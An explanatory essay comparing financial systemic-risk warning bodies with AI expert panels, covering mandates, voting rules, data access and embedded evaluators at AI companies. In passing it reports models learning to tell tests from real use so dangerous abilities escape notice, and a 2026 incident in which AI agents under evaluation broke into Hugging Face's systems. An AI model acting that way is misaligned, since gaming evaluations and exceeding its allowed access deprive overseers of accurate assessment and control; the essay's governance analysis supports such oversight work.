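# How an expert panel should warn about dangerous jumps in AI capability

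## What financial warning bodies and AI panels do

A financial warning body is a committee, usually of central bankers and regulators, that watches a whole financial system and warns the responsible authorities when it sees a serious danger building up. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each set one up after the 2008 financial crisis. AI now has similar bodies. The EU's scientific panel on AI, for instance, has 60 independent experts who took up their posts in June 2026 and can alert the European Commission's AI Office to large-scale risks from the most capable models.

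An expert panel on AI capability has to notice a dangerous change early, judge whether the evidence justifies a warning, and then get a response from someone with the power to act. Financial warning bodies have been doing this for about fifteen years, with mixed results. How much of their experience applies to AI is an open question.

### Why supervising single banks was not enough

In finance, systemic risk means the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which founded the EU's warning body, a disruption counts only if it could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning the households and businesses that banks serve. The EU's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both meanings apply when an AI model endangers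 the banking system.

An invented example shows how bank failures can spread. Banks A, B and C each have assets of €100 million, deposits of €85 million and capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) of €5 million. A has borrowed €10 million from B, and B has borrowed the same amount from C. A then loses €12 million on property loans and fails. Once its depositors have their money back, only €3 million remains for B. B's €7 million loss exceeds its capital, so B fails too, and C recovers €8 million of its €10 million. C survives with €3 million of capital. But if the liquidators of A and B sell property loans in a hurry and prices fall by 8%, C loses €3.2 million on its own €40 million of such loans and also fails.

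A supervisor who had examined C a week earlier would have found a sensible loan to a solvent bank. Most supervision before 2008 was of this kind. Joyez, Massengo and colleagues (2025) write in *European Systemic Risk Board*, a review from the Banque de France, that regulators concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to the risks facing the whole system. The UK government (2012) said that risks can emerge from the combined activities of firms that each look sound, and that no British authority had either the responsibility or the means to deal with them. American regulators worked separately from one another, and some of the firms whose distress deepened the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not banks. Better supervision of each firm would have helped, but somebody also needed the job of examining the firms together.

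### Three macroprudential bodies

A macroprudential body is an official body that watches the financial system as a whole instead of single firms. The EU's is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work on 20 January 2011. According to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a group of senior insiders, it has 78 member institutions and 37 votes. Most of the voters are governors of national central banks, and the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it. The ESRB has no binding powers. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but these have an effect only if they convince the people who receive them. By the end of 2024 it had issued four sets of warnings. Three were about residential property and covered 18 countries, and the other was a general warning in September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It had also made 30 recommendations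 on its own initiative.

Britain gave its equivalent more power. The Financial Policy Committee started inside the Bank of England in 2011 and took on its current regulatory role in 2013. It normally has 13 members: six Bank officials, five outsiders with financial experience, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and a non-voting member from the Treasury. As the Bank of England explains in *Financial Policy Committee*, the committee can give binding directions to the country's two main financial regulators, for example on how much capital banks must hold. It can also make recommendations to the regulators, who must explain publicly if they decline to follow them.

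The American body is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting and five non-voting members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. The Congressional Research Service, in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), stresses that the Council is not a regulator. It can put a non-bank firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by designating the firm as systemically important. It has designated four firms and had released all of them by 2018. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. In 15 years it has used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies only once, in 2012, on money market funds.

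So the ESRB, which cannot order anyone to act, has formally spoken out far more often than the Council. The counts are only a rough guide, because the Council also describes emerging threats in its annual reports. Still, they suggest that a body's willingness to speak out does not depend on its legal power, which is mildly encouraging for an AI panel that will have little such power.

### Warnings, recommendations and how they turn out

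A warning is a formal statement that a serious risk exists, addressed to someone able to reduce it. A recommendation is a formal request for specific remedial action, and at the ESRB it must include a timetable. The ESRB's founding law names only public bodies as addressees, including the European Union itself, member states, supervisors and the ECB in its supervisory role, and the ESRB does not write to banks. An AI panel that followed this model would write to a regulator or a government, and would reach AI developers only through them.

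ESRB warnings and recommendations differ most in how the addressee must respond. The addressee must act on a recommendation or explain why it has not, but, as Joyez and colleagues point out, it need not reply to a warning.

Anyone who wants to know whether a warning body is any good has to sort its record into four outcomes.

| | The harmful event follows | No such event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The body warns** | Hit | False alarm |
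| **The body stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Economists use this table mainly to test early-warning indicators, which are measurements that tend to change before the event they are used to predict. The classic method, from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises*, is to set a threshold for each indicator and treat a reading beyond it as a signal. A signal is separate from a formal warning, since a board may see a signal and decide not to warn, or may warn on other grounds.

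Filling in the table first requires two decisions, and both matter more than they seem to. The first is what counts as the event. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (2014), an ESRB expert group's study of indicators for making banks build up extra capital during booms, started from a central bank database of banking crises. The database's criteria include bank runs, bad loans above 20%, closures of banks holding at least 20% of the system's assets, and large public rescues. The group removed crises unrelated to a domestic credit boom and added "would-be" crises, which could well have happened if policy or some outside event had not intervened. Without that addition, a warning that led the authorities to prevent a crisis would count as a false alarm.

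The other decision is how long to wait for a crisis before counting a signal as a false alarm. Kaminsky and her co-authors allowed 24 months. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, allows three years in *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018). The ESRB group looked for signals between five years and one year before a crisis. If an indicator briefly crosses its threshold four years before a banking crisis, the signal is a false alarm under the BIS's rule but a hit under the ESRB group's.

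None of these economists expects to predict the date of a crisis. The ESM, the euro area's rescue fund for governments, says early-warning models aim to find out whether a system is so vulnerable that a sudden shock could cause a crisis. The shock is usually unpredictable.

### What an AI panel might warn about

The nearest thing in AI to a credit boom is a capability jump, which is an increase in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. Suppose the best score on a test of hacking skill has been rising by five points every six months. If a new model raises it by twenty points, that is a jump in size. If the trend implied that a model would pass the test in 2029 and one passes in 2026, that is a jump in timing. Harm becomes more likely after a jump, as it does in a credit boom, and people have had less time than they expected to prepare. Models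 can also exceed a dangerous level of capability through steady progress, without a jump.

A panel might warn about a new ability in one model, a faster trend across all models, or a danger that arises from how people use models. Each kind of warning needs different evidence and usually different recipients. The ESRB's June 2026 warning about AI and cyberattacks is an example that contains all three.

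When a warning is about a new ability, the evidence comes from testing a particular model, and the natural recipient is whoever regulates the model's developer. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is about the ability of the most advanced models to find flaws in software and write working exploits, the tools that turn a flaw into a break-in. The models need minutes or hours to build an exploit, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

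A faster trend in AI capability spans many developers' models, so a panel needs comparable measurements from many developers over time to detect it. Restraining a single company would change little. The ESRB expects attackers to eventually obtain comparable models through theft, leaks, open access or their own development. The people who most need to hear about a faster trend are those whose plans depend on the old one, such as a bank supervisor who assumes institutions have weeks to repair a newly discovered flaw.

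The way AI is used can create dangers even when the models gain no new abilities. If most of a country's banks give the same task to the same model, one fault affects all of them at once. This is close to the shared exposure to property loans that caused Bank C to fail. The ESRB points to dependence on a small number of AI providers, who depend in turn on cloud companies and widely shared open-source software. It adds that an institution may struggle even to find out where it is using AI. Testing the model will not reveal this sort of risk, because the evidence is held by the users, who must also carry out much of the remedy.

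The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) put everything in one document, which made sense because supervisors have to prepare for the combination of risks. An AI panel that wants others to be able to check its judgement later would do better to say whether it is warning about one model or about the trend, since a claim about the model can turn out right while a claim about the trend turns out wrong.

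### How far the comparison with finance holds

Financial warning bodies and AI panels are most alike in that their members must decide whether to warn about severe but rare events. The ESRB's expert group found 33 crisis episodes, including would-be crises, in 28 countries between 1970 and 2012, and six of those countries had none. A member of a national committee could serve several terms without seeing a crisis.

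They also depend on information that others hold. The ESRB normally receives data on individual institutions only in summary form, and it must give reasons when it asks for more. Its 2024 reviewers were still asking for it to have automatic access to detailed data, nearly fourteen years after it began operating. An AI panel starts in a worse position, because a developer knows what its unreleased models can do long before any outsider does.

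Firms also gain from delayed warnings. Banks earn money for as long as a boom lasts, and in 2008 the British government had to bail some of them out. An AI developer that holds back a model risks losing customers to a competitor, while much of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on people who never bought the product. Firms may well raise concerns anyway (the ESRB notes that several AI providers have said their coming models may be too powerful for unrestricted release), but it would be unwise to rely on them to do so.

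The comparison is much weaker on data, which is limited even in finance. Of the ESRB group's 33 episodes, 14 belonged to the single global crisis around 2008, and gaps in the indicator series left only 25 usable. The BIS economists consider crises too rare to calibrate an indicator on any one country, so they pool many countries. Even then, as a rule of thumb, a crisis follows only about half the time once an indicator crosses its threshold. An AI panel has no such pool. Many countries use much the same handful of leading models, so they are not separate trials, and the relevant history is only a few years long. The panel can count its errors the way financial bodies do, but it cannot borrow their thresholds or expect to estimate its own with similar confidence any time soon.

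AI-related risk can also rise faster than the credit risk these bodies monitor. The ESRB group wanted signals at least a year ahead because banks typically get a year to build up the extra capital, and credit booms are slow enough to allow it. But in the press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB reported that its board had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June. That change took one quarter, and the board's founding law requires only four ordinary meetings a year. Indicators also rest on historical relationships, and the BIS cautions that structural breaks can weaken them. A capability jump is by definition a break from the trend, so the indicators may be least reliable when a panel most needs them.

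The ESRB has more influence than its legal powers suggest, because many of its members come from national institutions that do have binding powers. A central bank governor who votes for a warning may return to an office that can act on it. Academics on an expert panel would not have such powers in their other jobs. The part of the ESRB most like such a panel is its Advisory Scientific Committee, which has 15 outside experts, mostly academics, and holds three of the ESRB's 37 votes through its chair and two vice-chairs. Outside experts do have one advantage over governors, which is that they can report that a regulator has been slow without criticizing their own employer. But they depend entirely on others to act on what they report.

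## Choosing the panel's mandate, members and voting rule

A panel's mandate determines when it may speak. Some panels summarize the science at set intervals, some answer a public authority's questions, and some can raise a formal alert without being asked. The two main international panels on AI only summarize. The EU scientific panel can raise alerts, which makes it the closest equivalent in AI to a financial warning body.

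### What each mandate allows

Summarizing published research is the easiest job to set up. The members need no legal power over companies, and governments that disagree about policy can still use the same account of the facts. But an annual report can miss a change that takes three months. Published research also lags behind the companies' own work, so a summary may leave out a dangerous model until it is on sale.

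A panel that answers questions is more useful to an official who has a decision to make this month, and the official can show it confidential material. But the official also chooses the questions and can avoid asking one whose answer would be awkward. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, avoids this problem by working on its own initiative as well as on request. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers urged Europe to build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. The Commission does not have to follow that advice.

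An alert starts a procedure and gives the addressee a dated document about a specific danger, so the addressee cannot say later that nobody told it. To raise alerts responsibly, a panel has to keep watch all year and protect the time for doing so. The ESRB can warn unasked, but EU laws also list 47 cases in which it must give an opinion, offer a consultation or take part in some other way. The ESRB's 2024 reviewers wondered whether all of this work was necessary, given its small staff. An AI panel that also answers a regulator's questions could easily spend its time on those instead of on dangers the regulator has not noticed, so a right to turn down requests would help.

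### The two international panels

The older of the two produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it at the British government's invitation, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The chair and the writers have final say over the text, so governments cannot change it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. In the 2026 edition, more than 100 experts reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

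The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal appointment process. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members must produce one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They can add short briefs when they think it necessary, but they may not cover military AI.

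UN officials and member states do not review or approve the panel's findings. This deliberately departs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers and a full cycle takes six or seven years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, but richer countries refused. The panel gained speed and independence, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

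The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that by the time the evidence for a policy is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

Their first brief followed on 21 September and dealt with a July incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the members concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, but they did not predict a severe loss of control.

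The members published their brief about two months after the break-in, which is quick for a UN body. They saved time by releasing an unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. But the brief explained an event that had already happened, and no government had to reply.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recommended splitting the work between two bodies. The UN would run a slow, broad process with deep involvement from member states, while a separate body would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie feared that a purely scientific UN panel would dilute the material on risk without gaining the political legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The panel the UN later created is fairly close to what Carnegie advised against. Its first report covered seven subjects, including education, the economy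 and child safety, and a panel with that much to cover will struggle to track monthly changes in what models can do.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On the day the UN brief came out, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for a stronger kind of body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at first, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

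The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Convening states is close to raising an alert, but the call leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. If governments decide, those with the most to lose from a meeting can argue that the evidence is not yet good enough. An expert panel with the right to trigger the meeting would avoid that problem. This would be a modest power, since the states could still meet without taking any action.

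The United States opposes the idea of a UN panel. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel, while 117 countries voted in favour. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Newsday quotes the same delegation as supporting cooperation among "like-minded nations" instead. In September, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Three weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (RTL Today, 2026, *'Globalist scheme'*).

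China did not endorse the call either, though it is reportedly not opposed to international oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Some cooperation has continued on a smaller scale. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

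Most leading AI developers are based in the United States and China. A new institution without these countries could still warn its own members' regulators, banks and hospitals, which need to prepare defences whatever the US government thinks. But it would be unlikely to see an American model before release unless the developer agreed or a member country made access a condition of sale.

### Inaction bias

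Whatever its mandate, a panel has to overcome inaction bias, the tendency not to warn when the drawbacks of warning are immediate and the benefit is uncertain.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will lead to cyberattacks costing €10 billion. A warning would make companies spend €100 million on precautions, which would halve the damage. On average the warning prevents €500 million of damage, five times what the precautions cost, so the panel should issue it. But nine times out of ten no attacks come, and the members seem to have wasted €100 million of other people's money. If the attacks do come, they still cause €5 billion of damage, and few people will thank the panel for preventing the other €5 billion. A member who cares about their reputation therefore has good reason to wait and ask for more evidence.

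The people in the chair and around the table can make this better or worse. Financial bodies differ a good deal on both.

| Body | Chair | Voting members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | President of the ECB | 37, mostly central bank governors, with three from its scientific committee | Usually by consensus, but a majority can decide |
| US Council | Treasury Secretary | 10, mostly heads of federal regulators | By vote; designating a firm takes two-thirds, including the Treasury Secretary |
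| UK Committee | Governor of the Bank of England | 12: six Bank officials, five outsiders and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority | By consensus if possible, otherwise by vote |
| UN panel | Two co-chairs, whom the members elect | 40 experts, if they choose to vote | The General Assembly set no rule |

At the ESRB, central bank governors judge one another's countries. A governor who votes to warn a neighbour about its housing market may see their own country warned next, which is a reason to be lenient. The board sent its housing warnings to groups of eight, five and five countries. Warning several at once was probably easier, since no government could complain of being singled out. The three scientists on the board have no national policy to defend, but the governors far outnumber them.

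The US arrangement puts an elected administration in charge. The Treasury Secretary can block the designation of a firm even if the other nine voters want it, and serves a president who would rather not hear that a boom is dangerous. In Britain the outside members have more influence, because the Bank's officials need at least one other vote for a majority. On an AI panel, the equivalent of the Treasury Secretary would be a minister whose job includes attracting AI investment, and making that minister the chair would be unwise.

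### What Edge and Liang found

Two studies by the economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang offer some evidence that a committee's design affects what it does. One, *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (2019), compiles the rules of financial stability bodies in 58 countries. The number of these countries with a committee that brought several financial agencies together rose from 11 in 2008 to 47 in 2018.

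They then sorted the committees by whether each had a formal basis, a chair, a voting process and tools for taking action. Twelve counted as strong, while 23 lacked at least two of these features. Only 13 could tell another agency to comply or explain, and only three of those could act directly. Finance ministries held the chair more often than central banks, which Edge and Liang took as a sign that committees would tend to delay.

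Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer*, examined whether the strong committees behaved differently in using this buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during booms. Using the buffer resembles issuing a warning because both are unpopular and come early. Thirteen of the 58 countries used it between 2015 and 2018. After allowing for credit growth and the severity of the last crisis, they estimated that countries with the strongest committees were twice as likely to use the buffer as countries with weaker ones. Where committees were strong, higher credit growth raised the probability of using it from 19% to 42%. Having a committee alone made little difference, and committees with more member agencies were less likely to use the buffer.

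Thirteen countries is a small sample, and a country that worries about crises may both build a strong committee and raise its buffer. Edge and Liang tried to allow for this by including each country's banking losses after 2008, which is a rough measure of worry at best. They also did not judge whether raising the buffer was the right decision. The later journal version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), complicates the point about finance ministries, because it reports that countries were even more likely to use the buffer where the committee or the ministry could set it directly. A political chair may do less harm when the chair has the power to act and will be blamed for not acting.

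Edge and Liang suspect that many governments created weak committees mainly to show voters that they had responded to the crisis. A government could do the same with an AI panel after a bad incident. The UN panel has a legal basis and two chairs, but it would count as weak by Edge and Liang's criteria because the Assembly gave it no voting process and no tools. These omissions would be a serious fault in a panel meant to warn, though they are acceptable in one meant to summarize research.

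### Majority, consensus and dissent

A consensus of 40 experts is harder to dismiss than a 23–17 vote. Searching for wording that everyone accepts also removes weak claims, though it can remove strong ones too. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the UN panel's definition of AI, which all 40 experts agreed on, avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. He blames an attempt to be neutral.

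For warnings, the bigger problem is that full consensus gives every member a veto. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a well-founded warning, independently of the others. A panel of 12 would agree unanimously 54% of the time, and a panel of 40 only 13% of the time, while either panel would almost always reach a simple majority. Real experts influence one another, so the unanimity figures are too pessimistic, but large panels that need everyone's agreement will still tend to stay silent.

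The ESRB seeks consensus but can vote if it doesn't reach it, so no single member can block a warning. The ESRB's reviewers say that majority voting and the act-or-explain rule together counteract a bias toward inaction. The reviewers were mostly ESRB insiders and had no comparison group, but the reasoning is sound, because a member who knows that the others can go ahead anyway has more reason to improve the text than to hold out. The EU scientific panel also decides by majority.

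A panel that decides by majority vote also has to decide how to report dissent. Publishing dissents shows the warning's recipient how confident the panel is and lets others check later who was right. But a company or ministry that dislikes the warning will quote the dissent, and may lobby the dissenters before the next vote. Publishing the vote count and the minority's reasons without names would keep most of the benefit. The panel should settle its approach before its first hard case. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, the British representative asked its members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to make the procedure public.

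### Pay and staff

Unpaid experts don't depend on the addressee for income, but someone else has to pay for their time. A professor with a full teaching load may have time for an annual report but be unable to clear three days for an urgent alert, while a large AI company can easily lend a researcher for a month. An unpaid panel may therefore depend more on industry. The Bank of England pays the outside members of its committee. The UN General Assembly made no provision for paying its panel and encouraged donors, including private companies, to support it with contributions they must disclose. Fixed fees from a public budget, set for the whole term, seem safer than either arrangement because neither the regulator nor a donor could cut them after an unwelcome warning.

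The secretariat may matter more than pay, since part-time members mostly react to what the staff give them. At the ESRB, the staff prepare the information for each quarterly risk assessment, and the discussion starts from the previous quarter's conclusions. The ESRB's reviewers value the staff as a check on members who favour their own countries. But the ECB supplies the staff and appoints their head after consulting the board, even though it can receive ESRB warnings as a bank supervisor. The reviewers wanted the board to appoint the head, for a five-year term renewable once.

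UN members tried to avoid a similar dependence. According to Oweke, they wanted the panel's secretariat to draw on several agencies rather than be given to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies, but it does not direct the scientific work.

Staff from the addressee know its procedures, can get its files quickly and cost little. But they also have careers there, which may make them reluctant to criticize it. If the AI Office had been slow to act on an earlier alert, for example, its own employees would have to prepare the paper reporting the delay. For a panel that can issue warnings, a separate secretariat is worth the extra money. If the budget cannot cover one, the panel should at least choose the head of its staff and control its own agenda.

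### Experts with industry ties

By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main job at a large American technology company. There is a good case for including such people, because they know how developers train and test models and can tell when a company's explanation for a surprising result makes no sense. Companies also fund so much AI research that excluding everyone with industry money would leave far fewer candidates. A warning supported by people from industry is also harder for other companies to dismiss.

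The case against them is that their employers gain from delay. Oweke points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Employees may see, without being told, which vote would hurt their careers. They would also learn early that the panel was considering a warning about their company or a competitor. Conflicts of interest can involve governments too. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the UN panel because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, it said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

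The voting rule determines how much harm a member with a conflict of interest can do. Four company employees on a panel of 40 can rarely change a majority vote, but any one of them can block a warning that requires consensus. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires panel members to disclose their interests when nominated and throughout their terms, but it does not require a member with a conflict to step aside. A panel that issues warnings needs such a requirement. Company experts could give evidence and check the technical claims, then leave the room while the others decide whether to warn about their employer or its direct competitors. This rule would exclude all company experts from decisions on industry-wide warnings, so the panel needs enough independent members to decide without them.

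## Getting access to models, data and incident reports

A panel can only warn about dangers it has evidence of, and a few companies hold most of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities. Financial warning bodies have had legal rights to information from the start, but have still lacked the data they needed at critical moments.

### What financial bodies could not see

The ESRB receives some data automatically, such as records of derivatives trades. To get detailed balance sheets of banks and insurers, it has to explain to the EU agencies that collect them why a particular institution matters to the whole system. It also has to consult the agencies on whether the request is proportionate, and they can ask for further justification. According to the ESRB's 2024 reviewers, the agencies have always handed over the data eventually, but the process is "cumbersome and slow".

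The delays mattered most in a crisis. In the market turmoil of March 2020, and when American banks failed in March 2023, the ESRB could not tell how risks to banks' and insurers' assets were interacting with risks to their funding. During the energy crisis of early 2022, it could not check whether energy market infrastructure was working properly, because it had no automatic access to data on orders.

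The duty to justify each request is also partly circular, because the ESRB must say where it thinks the danger is before it gets the data that would show where the danger is. A 2013 review found a case for simplifying the procedure, but in August 2024 the board was still writing to EU legislators about data sharing.

Sometimes comparable data did not exist. In October 2016 the ESRB recommended that national authorities collect a common set of figures on property lending, such as the size of new mortgages relative to the value of the home and the borrower's income. The authorities had until the end of 2020 to report back. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2021), which covers only the housing part of the recommendation, graded 21 of 31 authorities fully compliant and the other 10 largely compliant. That is a good result, but some indicators were still only planned after four years. The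 ESRB published its first eight housing warnings in November 2016, without waiting for the figures.

Britain's Financial Policy Committee, by contrast, knew roughly where a risk was in 2022, but not how large it had become. Many British pension schemes owe fixed pensions for decades ahead. To match those obligations, they used borrowed money to hold more long-term government bonds than they could otherwise afford, often through specialized funds. Suppose such a fund holds £100 million of bonds, £70 million of which it bought with borrowed money. If bond prices fall by 20%, the fund's own money shrinks from £30 million to £10 million. To get back to its original ratio of debt to assets, it has to sell about £47 million of its remaining £80 million of bonds. When many funds do this at once, prices fall further and they have to sell again.

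This spiral began after the British government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022. The Bank of England started buying bonds five days later and had bought £19.3 billion of them by mid-October. The committee had discussed the risk from these funds' borrowing in 2018 and wanted better monitoring, but it still lacked regular data four years later. Many of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, outside the reach of British regulators.

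An AI panel will often suspect a danger that it cannot yet measure, and many of the companies it needs to hear from will be abroad. The panel should then ask for specific data by a set date, and say so publicly if nobody supplies it.

### How the EU scientific panel gets company information

The EU scientific panel cannot demand documents from an AI company. It has to go through the AI Office, under Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The steps are as follows:

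1. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, writes a request. It must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and is asking for no more than the task needs.
2. At least a third of the members authorise the request. On a panel of 60, that means 20 people.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but if it asks the rapporteur for more information, the two weeks start again when the answer arrives.
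4. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request.
5. The rapporteur promises in writing to use the information only for the stated purpose and describes how they will protect it. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem.
6. The rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, can read the material for a limited time.

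Suppose the rapporteur needs a week to collect 20 authorisations. The AI Office asks a question on the last day of its two weeks, the rapporteur takes five days to answer, and the Office then takes another full two weeks. If the Commission writes to the company that same day and gives it three weeks to reply, the documents arrive after 61 days. Nothing in the regulation stops the Office from asking a second question, which would add more time.

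The first step is circular in the same way as the ESRB's procedure. A rapporteur who suspects that a model is dangerous, but doesn't know which internal document would show it, will struggle to prove that the request is no broader than necessary.

Only three panel members read the company's documents, but an alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 on a full panel. At least 28 of those votes must therefore come from people who have not read the documents. The regulation does not specify how much the three readers may tell the others. A summary that every voting member could read in a secure room would help, and it would not need to contain trade secrets.

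Any member can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but only an appointed rapporteur can request company information, and the Commission controls those appointments. If the Commission is slow to appoint a member as rapporteur, that member would have to rely on public evidence.

The panel has some protection against an unhelpful AI Office. The Office must give reasons when it refuses a request, and it regularly reports its decisions to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. Three members of the panel can also ask the chair to seek a hearing with outside witnesses, and the secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions. A hearing won't give the panel confidential documents, but it may help a rapporteur work out which ones to ask for.

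All of this concerns documents and information. Panel members can test a model on the Commission's behalf only if the Commission appoints them to do so under a separate power in the AI Act.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators called embedded assessors get access to a company's models and staff similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

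A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as to remove confidential information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show that the other terms differ a good deal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for all the assessors except Transluce.

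| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
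| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

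No company has a general veto over unfavourable reports, but some of these limits come close to one. Transluce's full findings on internal-only models go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will not see them. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

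Redactions can also leave a report with conclusions but little evidence. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's reasoning.

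OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the pilots, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but also to think they fall short of Altman's promise.

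Even with these limits, embedded assessors can see far more than an EU rapporteur. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines at OpenAI, so it can look for failures that nobody has described in advance. But a company that invites assessors in can withdraw the invitation. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant them any further access they request. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a company that ignores its requests or supplies misleading information. A panel would ideally have both the assessors' evidence and the Commission's legal power.

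### Why unreleased models matter most

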